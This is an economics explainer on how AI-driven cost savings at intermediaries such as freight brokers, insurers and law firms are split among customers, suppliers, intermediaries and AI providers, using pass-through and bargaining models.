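# Who captures the gains when AI lowers costs in intermediated markets

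## What an intermediary does and where a cost saving can go

An intermediary is a firm that stands between suppliers and customers and earns money from the transactions between them. A freight broker finds a trucking company for a manufacturer with goods to move. An insurer collects premiums from many households and pays for the losses of a few. A law firm fits the definition less well, since the lawyers who do the work are mostly its own staff and partners, but it too gives clients access to expertise they could not easily find or judge themselves. Much of the work in all three businesses consists of reading, writing, comparing and keeping records, which AI systems now do cheaply. When an intermediary's costs fall as a result, the saving may go to its customers or to several other parties, or it may be wasted.

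### What intermediaries do for their money

Daniel Spulber's *Market microstructure and intermediation* (1999) counts two kinds of firm as intermediaries: those that buy from suppliers and resell, and those that only help buyers and sellers meet and deal. Both kinds look for suppliers and customers, set prices and terms, and handle payments and records. His earlier article, *Market Microstructure and Intermediation* (1996), adds guarantees and "delegated monitoring", which means watching the supplier on the customer's behalf. Kathryn Judge's *Intermediary Influence* (2015) explains that this work is needed because one side of a deal usually knows things the other does not, and the two may never find each other unaided. Judge also noted, well before current AI systems, that better information technology was making it easier for people to overcome these obstacles.

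AI lowers the cost of some of these services more than others, most clearly search and matching. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists, lists search, screening, quoting, negotiation and scheduling as parts of an intermediary's work that AI agents (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) can do at low cost. An agent can request many quotes at once, compare them, book one and follow up. The economists expect agents to catch on early in markets such as insurance shopping and legal services, because buyers there know much less than sellers.

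Paperwork is almost as easy to automate. Expertise is only partly so, because AI can do much of the research and drafting, but a client with a lawsuit also pays for somebody who is answerable if the advice is wrong.

Pooling risk is different because automation can't remove the cost of payouts. AI may lower the cost of assessing insurance claims and may catch some fraud, but the insurer still has to pay $10,000 on a valid $10,000 claim. The same goes for guarantees, which are worth only as much as the money behind them.

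### A $100 sale

Suppose a customer pays an intermediary $100 for a sale and the intermediary pays the supplier $80. The $20 difference is the intermediary's gross margin. Running costs such as staff, offices and software take up $15 of it, leaving $5 in profit. AI then takes over part of the work and reduces the running costs to $9, a saving of $6. The $9 excludes what the intermediary pays for the AI, so the company selling the AI is one of the parties that could capture the saving.

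These proportions are realistic. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large American freight broker, reported revenue of $4,934 million for the second quarter of 2026. Out of every $100, about $85 went to trucking companies, shipping lines and other suppliers, about $10 to running costs (including about $7 for staff) and about $5 to operating profit. Operating profit was 5 percent of revenue but 35 percent of gross margin. The company reports the 35 percent figure as its operating margin, which a reader used to margins calculated on revenue could mistake for a sign of enormous profits.

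The $15 in the example is an average that combines marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer, with fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers the firm serves. Suppose the intermediary makes 10,000 sales a year, and the $15 consists of $8 of marginal cost (an employee's time on the calls and forms for that one sale) and $7 of fixed cost ($70,000 a year for the office and systems). AI might cut the $8 to $2, or it might cut the yearly bill from $70,000 to $10,000. Running costs come to $9 a sale either way, but the firm's incentives differ. With the supplier's $80 included, one more sale used to cost $88. If AI cuts the marginal cost, that sale costs $82, and a customer who offers $86 becomes worth serving. If AI cuts only the fixed cost, the extra sale still costs $88, and the firm has no more reason than before to accept $86. A cut in fixed costs can still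 lower prices, but more slowly, by letting new firms open that could not have covered their overheads before.

### Where the $6 can go

Each row after the first in this table assigns the whole $6 saving to a single use, because the extreme cases are easier to see. In practice, several parties usually share a saving.

| Use of the $6 | Customer pays | Supplier receives | Running costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
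| Before AI | $100 | $80 | $15 | $5 |
| Lower price | $94 | $80 | $9 | $5 |
| Higher pay to the supplier | $100 | $86 | $9 | $5 |
| Profit | $100 | $80 | $9 | $11 |
| Better service | $100 | $80 | $9 + $6 of extra service | $5 |
| Wages | $100 | $80 | $9 + $6 of extra pay | $5 |
| AI fees | $100 | $80 | $9 + $6 to the AI provider | $5 |
| Costs of extra rivals | $100 | $80 | $9 + $6 of duplicated overheads | $5 |

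In the last four rows, the totals are the same as before AI, so an outsider who sees only a firm's price, its payments to suppliers and its profit would conclude that AI had saved nothing.

Whether the price falls depends a good deal on competition. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that firms pass cost changes on to customers their rivals are also competing for, and absorb them when customers are captive. But intermediaries also compete for suppliers. When trucks are scarce, a broker with lower running costs can outbid other brokers for one, and the $6 goes to the trucking company.

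Better service is a real gain, but it is hard to measure. Dave Bozeman, C.H. Robinson's chief executive, says the company's AI program needs "first and foremost" to produce better service for customers and carriers, and it may well be doing so. Still, $6 spent on faster quotes is worth $6 to the customer only if the customer would have paid that much for them.

How much workers gain in wages depends on which workers are counted. Quartz (2026) gives the example of a junior law firm associate who does more work with AI for the same salary. At C.H. Robinson, average headcount fell 10.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while spending on personnel rose 0.9 percent, mainly because of higher bonuses. Spending per remaining employee therefore rose roughly 13 percent. Some of that increase may only reflect lower-paid jobs being cut first, and the people who left received none of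 it.

AI providers can charge a usage fee or an access fee, which Athey and Scott Morton (2025) analyze separately in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. A usage fee rises with the amount of work the AI does. If AI saves an intermediary $6 per sale but the provider charges $4 of that, the intermediary's marginal cost falls by only $2, so it has less reason to cut its price. An access fee is a flat charge, say $40,000 a year. Over 10,000 sales this also comes to $4 each, but it acts as a fixed cost, and in Athey and Scott Morton's model it keeps new firms out. Either fee can be high if few companies sell AI. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) warn that a small number of powerful AI firms would restrict output to raise prices, at consumers' expense.

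The costs of extra rivals are the least obvious item on the list. If the intermediary keeps the $6, its profit per sale more than doubles, and other firms will want to enter the business. AI makes entry easier because, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, it lowers the minimum size at which a firm can survive in many of the markets that use it. Entry often pushes prices down, which benefits customers. But suppose the price stays at $100 and the newcomers only take a share of the existing customers. The original firm now has $2 of marginal cost per sale and $70,000 of overheads. Once its sales have dropped from 10,000 to about 5,400, those overheads come to $13 a sale, running costs are back at $15, and profit is back at $5, because the saving has gone to cover the overheads of the additional firms.

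A firm's saving can also be offset by the costs it creates for others. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, AI makes a tailored cover letter nearly free, so applicants send many more of them and employers spend more on sorting through them. Similarly, if freight brokers each asked ten times as many trucking companies for a quote, those companies could spend more on answering requests.

### How far the price can fall

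If the supplier still receives $80 and the profit on each sale is still $5, the lowest possible price after the saving is $80 + $9 + $5 = $94. That is a fall of 6 percent, although running costs have fallen by 40 percent. More generally:

*largest percentage fall in price = running costs as a share of the price × percentage cut in running costs*

If an intermediary's running costs are 15 percent of the price customers pay, cutting those costs by 40 percent would allow the price to fall by 6 percent (15 percent × 40 percent). Eliminating them entirely would allow a fall of at most 15 percent. At C.H. Robinson, where running costs are just under 10 percent of revenue, a 40 percent cut would allow a price fall of about 4 percent.

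Prices can fall further at firms that do more of the work themselves. If a law firm's salaries and overheads took $65 of every $100 in fees, the same 40 percent cut in those costs would allow fees to fall by up to 26 percent. The potential saving is therefore small for a freight broker's customers and could be much larger for a law firm's clients, though the firm may not pass it on.

Either condition can fail. Competition might also eliminate the $5 of profit, and the price could then fall to $89. The supplier might accept less than $80, either because AI has lowered the supplier's own costs or because the supplier has lost bargaining power. If it has only lost bargaining power, the customer's extra gain is the supplier's loss, and AI has saved nothing more.

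### Who is better off

Economists measure gains from trade as surplus. Consumer surplus is the most a customer would have paid minus the price. Producer surplus is what a seller receives minus the least it would have accepted. A customer who would have paid $110 has a surplus of $10 when the price is $100 and $16 when it is $94. A trucking company that would have taken the load for $76 has a surplus of $4 when it receives $80.

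If the same sales take place, total surplus is the same whether the $6 goes to the customer or to the intermediary's owners. But a lower price also brings in new customers. Someone who values the service at $97 will not buy it at $100. Serving that person now costs $89, made up of the supplier's $80 and the intermediary's $9, all treated as marginal cost. The sale would therefore create $8 of surplus, which is lost if the price stays at $100. At $94 the sale goes ahead, and the customer gets $3 of the surplus and the intermediary gets $5. Even someone who is indifferent between customers and shareholders therefore has a reason to care about prices.

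The incidence of a gain or burden is how it is finally divided among the parties, regardless of who receives or pays it first. In the familiar case of a sales tax, the shop sends the money to the government, but its shoppers bear the tax if prices rise by the full amount. With AI, the intermediary receives the $6 first because the saving is in its own running costs, but it may not keep the money. The customer may also pass its gain on. A food company gains when it pays $94 for freight instead of $100, but if freight makes up 5 percent of the shelf price of its products, shoppers can gain at most 0.3 percent of that price.

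Whether costs fell, whether prices fell, and who is better off are separate questions that people often confuse. AI's effect on prices is hard to measure because the right comparison is with the price customers would have paid without AI, which nobody observes. In the second quarter of 2026, C.H. Robinson charged its truckload customers about 25.5 percent more per mile than a year earlier, before fuel surcharges, despite its automation, because trucking companies' charges to C.H. Robinson had risen 29 percent. AI may still have kept the customers' price lower than it would otherwise have been, but we can't tell from the price alone.

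One way around the problem is to compare industries that use AI heavily with those that do not. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, did this for 61 private industries in the US national accounts, examining costs and prices separately. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the industries that used AI most grew about 2 percent a year more slowly than in the rest, relative to earlier trends, and labor and materials contributed less to the growth. They say that they have not shown cause and effect, and that AI could also raise prices while firms recover what they spend on engineers, equipment and energy. AI also seems unlikely to account for much of a gap that opened so early. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and the burst of inflation in those two years affected some industries more than others.

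Even a proven fall in prices would not settle who is better off. Service may have got worse, or former employees may have lost more than customers gained. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a country can end up poorer after adopting AI if it pays large fees to a foreign provider while displaced workers crowd into other jobs and lower wages in those jobs. Shahidi and colleagues write more generally that "efficiency improvements do not determine the distribution of rents", where rents are earnings beyond what it takes to keep someone in the business.

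The optimistic view still has a solid basis. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson writes that productivity is among the best predictors of the wages a business pays and the prices it charges. Syverson argues that lower costs mean lower prices, even for a monopoly, outside some peculiar theoretical cases. This argument concerns whether prices fall, not by how much, so it would hold even if a firm saved $6 and cut its price by 50 cents. For the public-benefit claim to be true, AI must lower the cost of services such as insurance, legal work and freight, and most of the saving must reach the public, chiefly through lower prices.

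## How much of a cost saving reaches the price

The pass-through rate, written ρ (rho), is the change in price per one-dollar change in unit cost. If the intermediary in the $100 sale saves $6 and cuts its price by $3, ρ is 0.5. Economists developed much of the theory for taxes, but it also applies to savings, because a $1 tax on each sale raises the seller's unit cost by $1 and a $1 saving lowers it by $1. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) combines the results for competitive markets, monopolies and the cases in between in one framework.

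### Perfect competition

In a perfectly competitive market, each firm is too small to influence the price, which settles where customers want to buy exactly as much as firms want to sell. Let D(p) be the quantity customers buy at price p, and let t be the change in unit cost from today's level. Firms then supply S(p − t), because a cost increase of $1 affects them just as a price cut of $1 would. The market balances when

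*D(p) = S(p − t)*

Now suppose costs fall by $1 and the price falls by ρ. Customers buy more because the price is lower, and firms supply more because they are better off by 1 − ρ on each sale. The two increases have to match. Ignoring minus signs, ρ times the slope of demand must therefore equal 1 − ρ times the slope of supply. Solving for ρ, and turning the slopes into elasticities (the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent), gives

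*ρ = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)*

If the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 3, the pass-through rate ρ is 0.75, so a $6 saving lowers the price by $4.50. If firms can expand without raising their unit costs, the supply elasticity is infinite and the price falls by the full $6.

The side of the market that responds less to price gets more of the saving. When customers buy about the same amount at any price, firms that all want to expand can only take business from one another, so they bid the price down by nearly the full saving.

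### Monopoly

Suppose instead that the intermediary in the $100 sale has no rivals. Its marginal cost is $88 ($80 for the supplier and $8 of its own), and it makes 10,000 sales a year. Demand is linear, so each dollar off the price brings in the same number of new customers, about 833 here, and nobody will pay more than $112.

If a is the highest price anyone will pay and c is marginal cost, profit is proportional to (p − c)(a − p). That expression is largest halfway between the two:

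*p = (a + c) / 2*

With a marginal cost of $88, the firm's most profitable price is $100. If AI cuts $8 of that cost to $2, marginal cost falls to $82 and the most profitable price falls to $97. Half the saving reaches the price, whatever the slope of the straight demand line. Sales rise to 12,500. Customers' surplus rises by $33,750 a year and the firm's profit by $67,500.

The answer is very different if demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that each 1 percent off the price always raises sales by the same percentage. The monopolist then maximizes profit by charging a fixed multiple of marginal cost, equal to elasticity / (elasticity − 1). If it charges $100 when its marginal cost is $88, the elasticity must be about 8.3 and the multiple about 1.14. When marginal cost falls by $6 to $82, the price falls by $6.82 to $93.18. With this kind of demand, ρ equals the multiple, so it is always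 above one.

Both demand curves have the same elasticity at $100, but they differ in curvature. With a constant elasticity, each further dollar off brings in more new customers than the last, which makes deep price cuts worthwhile. *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (Koh, 2026) gives the general formula for the pass-through rate of a monopolist with constant marginal cost, ρ = 1/(2 − κ), where the curvature κ is 0 for linear demand and above 1 for constant-elasticity demand.

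Knowing how sensitive customers are to price today isn't enough to predict what AI will do to prices. Koh cites research on simulated cereal data in which several demand models gave similar elasticities and markups but substantially different pass-through. Weyl and Fabinger's rough guide is that niche products that a few people value very highly tend to have high pass-through, while useful products that save everybody about the same amount of money tend to have low pass-through. Freight brokerage probably belongs with the useful products, and some specialist legal advice with the niche ones.

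### A handful of firms

Most markets lie between these extremes. Weyl and Fabinger describe them with a conduct parameter, θ, which equals the markup, as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of market demand. The parameter is 0 under perfect competition, where there is no markup, and 1 under monopoly.

When every firm's unit cost falls by $1, customers gain ρ on each sale. Firms gain in two ways. They keep 1 − ρ on each existing sale, and the lower price brings new sales that each earn a markup, which is worth θρ for every existing sale. Dividing the customers' gain by the firms' gain gives

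*customers' gain / firms' gain = ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)*

For the monopolist with linear demand, θ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, which matches $33,750 divided by $67,500. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, later corrected other formulas by Weyl and Fabinger, on the arrival of outside supply in a market.

The standard example has n identical firms that each decide how much to sell, with linear demand p = a − bQ, where Q is total sales. A firm that sells one more unit receives the price but also pushes that price down slightly, which costs it b on each of the q units it already sells. It expands until

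*a − bQ − bq = c*

Since Q = nq, the price works out at

*p = (a + nc) / (n + 1)*

In this model, if marginal cost falls by $1 for all n firms, the price falls by n/(n + 1) dollars. Since θ is 1/n, the ratio of customers' gain to firms' gain is n/2. With two firms, $4 of a $6 saving reaches the price, and customers and firms split the gain evenly. With five firms, $5 reaches the price, and customers gain 2.5 times as much as the firms.

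θ also applies to insurers and freight brokers, which mostly quote prices rather than choose quantities. Weyl and Fabinger show that when similar firms compete on price, θ equals 1 minus the share of a firm's lost customers who go to rivals. If a broker raises its price and 80 percent of the customers it loses move to other brokers, θ is 0.2, the same as with five firms that choose quantities.

### One firm's saving or everybody's

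All of this, including the ratio of gains in this table, assumes that every firm saves. If an intermediary adopts AI before its rivals, much less of its saving may reach customers. In the quantity-setting model, the market price depends on the average marginal cost of all the firms, so a $1 saving at a single firm lowers the price by only $1/(n + 1).

| Number of firms | Price cut if every firm saves $6 | Customers' gain / firms' gain | Price cut if one firm saves $6 |
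|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 0.5 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | 1 | $2.00 |
| 5 | $5.00 | 2.5 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $5.45 | 5 | $0.55 |

Suppose five firms each charge $100 and have a marginal cost of $88, and one of them uses AI to cut its marginal cost to $82. The price falls to $99. The adopter now earns $17 on each sale instead of $12 and sells 42 percent more, so its earnings before fixed costs double. Its rivals' earnings fall by 16 percent, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI as well. Once all five firms use AI, the price is $95, and each firm earns only 17 percent more than before any of them adopted it.

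So customers may benefit little when the first firms adopt AI, and a good deal more once rivals get the same saving. That could happen quickly where AI providers sell the same tools to everyone, and slowly where the saving depends on a firm's own data or on years of reorganizing its work.

An American merger case provides evidence of the difference between savings to one firm and savings to a whole industry. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission went to court to stop the office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot from merging, and the companies claimed that they had historically passed two-thirds of cost reductions on to customers. *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) compared Staples' monthly prices for 30 products with both chains' costs for the same products, to separate cost changes that only Staples experienced from those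 common to both. Staples cut its prices by about 1.5 percent when its costs alone fell by 10 percent, and by about 8.5 percent when the whole industry's costs fell by that much. Leaving out Office Depot's costs gave a figure of 5.7 percent, which mixes the two effects.

The court relied on the lower estimate when it blocked the merger. That estimate came from one side of the lawsuit, since Ashenfelter testified for the Commission. Of the 30 products it covered, 17 were pens, which made up 2.3 percent of Staples' sales. But a second set of products, which the merging companies' own expert had put together, gave nearly identical results.

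Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018) studied Belgian manufacturers across a wider range of industries in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*. They estimate that a typical firm cuts its price by about 6 percent when its own costs fall by 10 percent and its competitors' prices stay the same, and by about 4 percent when its competitors cut their prices by 10 percent and its own costs stay the same. If all the firms' costs fall by 10 percent, each cuts its price by 6 percent, then by another 2.4 percent in response to its competitors' 6 percent cuts, and so on until prices have fallen by the full 10 percent. In Koh's two-firm example of the same process, a firm passes on half of a cost change if its rival's price stays the same, and four-fifths if both firms face the change and both respond.

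Amiti and colleagues also found that small firms pass on all of a change in their own costs, while firms with at least 100 workers pass on slightly less than half. The table seems to show the opposite, since a firm with nine rivals hardly moves the price. The results probably differ because the table assumes identical products. If every broker's service is the same, there is one market price, and a small broker with lower costs does best to charge that price and take on more business. A manufacturer whose product differs from its rivals' sets its own price and can cut it. Spot freight seems closer to the broker example and legal work to the manufacturer example. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, concludes that with differentiated products there is no general relationship between a firm's market share and how much it passes on.

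### Marginal costs, fixed costs and percentages

Fixed costs do not appear in any of these pricing formulas, so the monopolist would keep all of a saving in overheads unless new firms entered the market. RBB Economics says that firms may pass on fixed costs in some circumstances, and recommends checking whether they do.

Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on the time period. The salary of an employee who arranges freight is a fixed cost this month. If AI saves that employee 20 minutes a load, the broker's cost of handling one more load does not fall, unless its staff were already too busy to take it on. Over a year or two, the broker can handle more loads without hiring, so the time saved lowers its marginal cost. AI that saves staff time may therefore do little to lower prices until firms have adjusted their staffing.

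Full pass-through can also look partial when it is measured in percentages. Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, gives the example of a product that sells for $4 and has a marginal cost of $2, $1 of which is for a commodity. Suppose the commodity's cost rises by 20 cents. If the seller raises its price by 20 cents, it has passed on the increase dollar for dollar. But marginal cost has risen by 10 percent and the price by only 5 percent, so pass-through measured in percentages is one half.

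Sangani argues that much of the incomplete pass-through in earlier research comes from measuring changes in percentages rather than dollars. In data on gas stations in Perth, Australia, and on several food products, retail prices nearly always moved one for one with commodity costs in dollars, even though they moved by less in percentage terms. These cost changes affected every firm in a market, and Sangani cautions that the result may not hold when only one firm's costs change.

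The gap between the two measures is especially wide for intermediaries because their own running costs are such a small part of the price. In the $100 sale, a 40 percent cut in running costs lowers the price by only 6 percent, even if the customer gets all of the saving. Someone who compared the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the customer had received only 15 percent of it. The estimates for Staples and for Belgian manufacturers are also in percentages. For a firm with a price of $100 and a marginal cost of $88, the Belgian figure of 0.6 means passing on about 68 cents of each dollar of a change in marginal cost.

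### Customers who compare prices

An average pass-through rate can also hide large differences between customers. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* models a market where captive customers see only one firm's price and others compare several. Firms vary their prices because a high price earns more from captive customers, while a low price wins those who compare.

In the simplest version of the model, each customer buys one unit at any price up to some maximum, say $112. Any price then equals marginal cost plus some fraction μ of the gap between marginal cost and the maximum. The paper proves that these fractions depend only on which customers consider which firms, so they stay the same when all firms' costs change together. The pass-through rate at each price is therefore 1 − μ.

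An offer of $94 is a quarter of the way from a marginal cost of $88 to $112. If marginal cost falls to $82, the equivalent offer is $82 plus a quarter of the $30 gap, or $89.50, which is $4.50 lower. An offer of $100, which is halfway up, falls by $3, and an offer of $112 doesn't fall.

For two identical firms, the paper's formula for the average price customers pay implies that ρ equals the share of customers who compare. If 60 percent compare, 60 cents of each dollar saved reaches the average price. Captive customers also benefit, because the firms can't tell them from customers who compare and have to offer everyone the same price. In this example, captive customers receive about 54 cents of each dollar saved and customers who compare receive about 64 cents. If the firms could tell them apart, captive customers would pay $112 before and after the saving, and the price for customers who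 compare would fall by the full saving.

The paper also cites a study of German and French fuel markets that is consistent with this. After tax changes, the lowest prices, which well-informed drivers pay, responded more than the average prices that uninformed drivers pay.

### Small savings and slow price cuts

Changing prices takes work, so firms may not bother when their costs have barely moved. *Asymmetric Wholesale Pricing* (Ray, Chen and colleagues, 2006) uses this reluctance among retailers to explain why wholesale prices respond unevenly to small cost increases and decreases but evenly to large ones. If AI saves an intermediary 50 cents a sale this spring and another 50 cents in the autumn, the intermediary may keep both savings until the total is large enough to justify new price lists or contracts.

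The pass-through rate may change over the course of a large saving. Suppose the first $3 of a saving reaches the price in full but only half of the next $3 does, because suppliers are running out of capacity. Weyl and Fabinger show that the gain should be divided using an average pass-through rate weighted by quantity. If sales are 10,000 during the first stage and 12,000 during the second, the weighted average is 0.73, compared with a simple average of 0.75.

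Firms also seem to pass on cost increases sooner than cost decreases, as Peltzman (1998) found in *Prices Rise Faster Than They Fall*. The pattern isn't universal, since Ashenfelter and colleagues found no significant difference between the two at Staples. RBB Economics concludes from its review that such differences may exist in the short run but do not last.

An intermediary that eventually passes on all its savings can still gain from the delay if its costs keep falling. Suppose AI lowers the firm's unit cost by $1 every year, and its price follows one year later. While costs keep falling, the firm's margin is $1 per unit wider than it would be if prices adjusted at once.

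AI could also change these delays. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI may change how costs feed into prices, partly by affecting how readily firms adjust their prices and how closely they follow their competitors.

### Does incomplete pass-through prove weak competition?

Many things other than competition affect the pass-through rate, so it is poor evidence of how competitive a market is. Firms that keep part of a cost saving may still be competing hard. RBB Economics does find that in many models competition raises the pass-through of an industry-wide saving, provided that demand isn't too strongly curved, but it found few empirical studies of the relationship.

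High pass-through does not prove strong competition. The monopolist with constant-elasticity demand passed on $6.82 of a $6 saving. Its customers gained about $93,000 a year, but its profit also rose by about $81,000 because the lower price brought in many new sales. The gas stations Sangani studied passed on wholesale costs in full, yet they charged different prices for identical fuel, and there was substantial evidence that their prices were above cost. Neither would happen under perfect competition.

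Low pass-through doesn't prove that competition is weak. Under perfect competition, a saving at one firm has no effect on the price, and Ashenfelter and colleagues warn that one can't infer the extent of competition from an estimate of firm-specific pass-through. Prices that fall more slowly than they rise aren't a reliable sign of market power either. Kimmel (2009), in *Why Prices Rise Faster Than They Fall*, notes that Peltzman found no link between this pattern and concentration, which left economists puzzled about why it also occurs in competitive industries.

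Even in a perfectly competitive market, customers may get only a small part of an industry-wide saving in marginal cost. Suppose many freight brokers compete so hard that none of them earns more than it needs to stay in business, and AI saves each of them $6 a load. They all try to book more loads, but trucks are scarce, and a 1 percent rise in what trucking companies receive adds only 0.25 percent to capacity. If the demand elasticity is 1, the pass-through rate ρ is 1/(1 + 1/0.25), or 0.2. Customers pay $1.20 less per load, and trucking companies receive $4.80 more.

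## How the rest is divided among supplier, intermediary and AI provider

The trucking companies in the last example had no power over prices, but they received $4.80 of a $6 saving because trucks were scarce. A supplier or AI provider with market power can raise its price even when it has spare capacity. The intermediary may therefore lose part of the saving to higher prices before it decides what to charge its customers.

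### Two markups on one sale

Double marginalization happens when a supplier and the firm it sells to both have market power and each add a markup, which raises the final price above what one merged firm would charge. Joseph Spengler argued in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950) that a merger between two such firms can lower prices, whereas a merger between rivals tends to raise them.

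The monopolist intermediary in the earlier $100 sale pays the supplier $80, has $8 of marginal cost of its own, and faces linear demand from customers who will pay at most $112. If the $80 goes to a single supplier whose own cost is $56, the supplier earns $24 on each sale and the intermediary earns $12, before fixed costs.

To see why the supplier would choose $80, let s be its own cost, w the price it charges the intermediary, and c the intermediary's own marginal cost. The intermediary sets its price halfway between its total marginal cost, w + c, and the highest price anyone will pay, a. Sales are then proportional to a − c − w, and the supplier's profit to (w − s)(a − c − w). That profit is largest when

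*w = (a − c + s) / 2*

which gives (112 − 8 + 56)/2, or $80.

If the two firms merged, each sale would cost them $64, and their most profitable price would be $88. Sales would double from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, and combined profit would rise from $360,000 to $480,000. Customers and owners would both be better off. As separate companies, neither takes into account that its markup reduces the other's sales.

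Suppose AI cuts the intermediary's marginal cost from $8 to $2. The supplier raises its price from $80 to $83, and the intermediary lowers its price from $100 to $98.50. For each dollar saved, the customer pays 25 cents less, the supplier receives 50 cents more, and the intermediary's unit margin grows by 25 cents. The customer got 50 cents in the previous section, where the supplier's price stayed at $80. The supplier can take half of the saving because each dollar the intermediary saves is another dollar it could pay the supplier.

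The split of the yearly totals is less even than the split in cents, because the firms also earn their markups on the additional sales. The supplier gains $63,750, the intermediary $31,875 and the customers about $15,900, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1.

The split between the two firms changes if the intermediary moves first. Suppose it commits to adding a fixed fee to whatever the supplier charges, as a broker might with a flat fee per load. Its best fee is $32, and the supplier responds by charging $68, so the customer still pays $100. When AI saves the intermediary $6, it cuts its fee to $29 and the supplier raises its price to $69.50. The customer again gets 25 cents of each dollar saved, but now the intermediary keeps 50 cents and the supplier gets 25. In this example, a firm earns more if it can commit to its price first, but customers pay the same whichever firm does so.

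These fractions depend on linear demand. With a constant elasticity of 5 instead, the supplier's best price is $72. The intermediary charges 1.25 times its total marginal cost of $80, so the customer's price is again $100. After the $6 saving, the customer's price falls by $9.38, and the supplier cuts its own price by $1.50 because lower prices bring in so many new customers under this kind of demand. As with a single monopolist, the curvature of demand can matter more than the number of markups.

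Competition among suppliers also limits how much they can take. With linear demand and five identical suppliers that each decide how much to sell, their price rises by only 17 cents for each dollar the intermediary saves. The many small trucking companies have even less power. A hospital group that dominates its city is closer to the case of a single supplier when it deals with a health insurer.

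### Contracts and bargaining

The two firms lose $120,000 a year by trading at $80, so they have a good reason to look for a better contract. The supplier could charge its own cost of $56 for each sale and take its profit as a yearly lump sum. The intermediary's marginal cost would then be $64, and it would choose the merged firm's price of $88. If AI cut that marginal cost by $6, the intermediary would lower its price to $85, so the customer would get 50 cents of each dollar saved, twice as much as before.

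The other 50 cents adds to the two firms' combined margin, and bargaining determines who gets it. In the standard theory, each side receives what it could earn without a deal, plus a share of the additional profit the deal creates, called its bargaining weight. In the example, the AI saving raises combined profit by $127,500 a year. If the weights are equal and neither firm has an alternative, each gets $63,750 of the increase.

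Alternatives can shift the split even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the intermediary could take its AI system to another supplier and earn $60,000 a year more there than it could have earned without AI. Its gain then rises to $93,750. But if rival intermediaries have the same AI, the supplier's alternative improves too. If it also improves by $60,000, the intermediary's gain falls back to $63,750. Having an AI system that rivals lack therefore helps an intermediary bargain with its suppliers as well as compete with its rivals.

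Many firms negotiate only a price per unit, without a lump sum. Let β be the intermediary's bargaining weight, from 0 if the supplier dictates the price to 1 if the intermediary does. With linear demand and no alternatives on either side, the negotiated price is

*w = s + (1 − β)(a − c − s) / 2*

When the intermediary saves $1, the supplier's price rises by (1 − β)/2 dollars, and the customer and the intermediary each get (1 + β)/4 dollars. The table compares the arrangements.

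| Arrangement | Customer gets | Supplier gets | Intermediary keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sets its price first | 25¢ | 50¢ | 25¢ |
| Intermediary sets its fee first | 25¢ | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| Negotiated unit price, equal weights | 37.5¢ | 25¢ | 37.5¢ |
| Negotiated unit price and lump sum | 50¢ | Share of the other 50¢ | Share of the other 50¢ |
| Merger of the two | 50¢ | 50¢ to the merged firm's owners | |

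Customers benefit from a tough negotiator in this setting. With equal bargaining weights, the supplier's price before AI is $68 instead of $80, and the customer pays $94 instead of $100.

Customers don't necessarily benefit from bigger intermediaries. If the supplier sets its price without negotiating and demand is linear, it charges $80 whether it faces one intermediary or five. Five intermediaries paying $80 would charge customers $92. If they merged into one, customers would pay $100 and the supplier would still charge $80. A merger can lower the supplier's price if it gives the buyer more bargaining weight or makes its threat to leave more credible. In Germain Gaudin's analysis of negotiated prices, *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition* (2018), the effect depends on how retailers pass input prices on to shoppers. A supplier has more reason to hold its price down if an increase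 would reach shoppers and reduce sales. Even if a merger does lower the supplier's price, the merged firm has fewer rivals to force it to pass the saving on to customers.

In *Market Structure and Cost Pass-Through in Retail* (2017), Gee Hee Hong and Nicholas Li used data from a large American retailer to compare three kinds of product: national brands, store brands made by other companies, and store brands made by the retailer itself. They conclude that removing a markup raises pass-through directly but can also lower it indirectly, because the product gains market share and the seller then has less reason to pass on a change in cost. An insurer that bought repair shops or clinics might see the same two effects, but estimates for groceries should not be applied directly to insurance.

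### Adding the AI provider

So far the intermediary has had the whole $6 to share. Suppose instead that it has to buy AI from a single provider, which charges a fee for each sale and spends 50 cents doing the work. A higher fee makes the intermediary's service more expensive, so the provider loses some business, but not much. In the linear example with the supplier moving first, each extra dollar on the fee reduces sales by only about 2 percent. The provider therefore does best by charging just under $6, the point at which the intermediary could do equally well with its old staff. The supplier still receives $80, the customer still pays $100, and the intermediary earns what it did before AI.

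The cost of the human work that AI replaces, rather than resistance from the final customer, limits the AI provider's fee. If a second provider had the same costs and the two competed on price alone, they would bid the fee down to about 50 cents, leaving $5.50 for the supplier and intermediary to divide.

Athey and Scott Morton study a monopoly AI provider in a model of a whole economy. In one industry, many firms sell different versions of a service, and new firms enter until profits just cover fixed costs. Each firm adopts AI fully or not at all, and those that adopt it no longer need less-skilled workers. These workers move to a second industry and push down wages there. The provider is foreign, so its fees leave the country.

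The AI provider charges both a usage fee and an access fee. The usage fee leads to double marginalization again, because it raises the cost of every sale and firms add their own markup to it. If firms charge 1.25 times marginal cost, a usage fee of $1 per sale raises the customer's price by $1.25.

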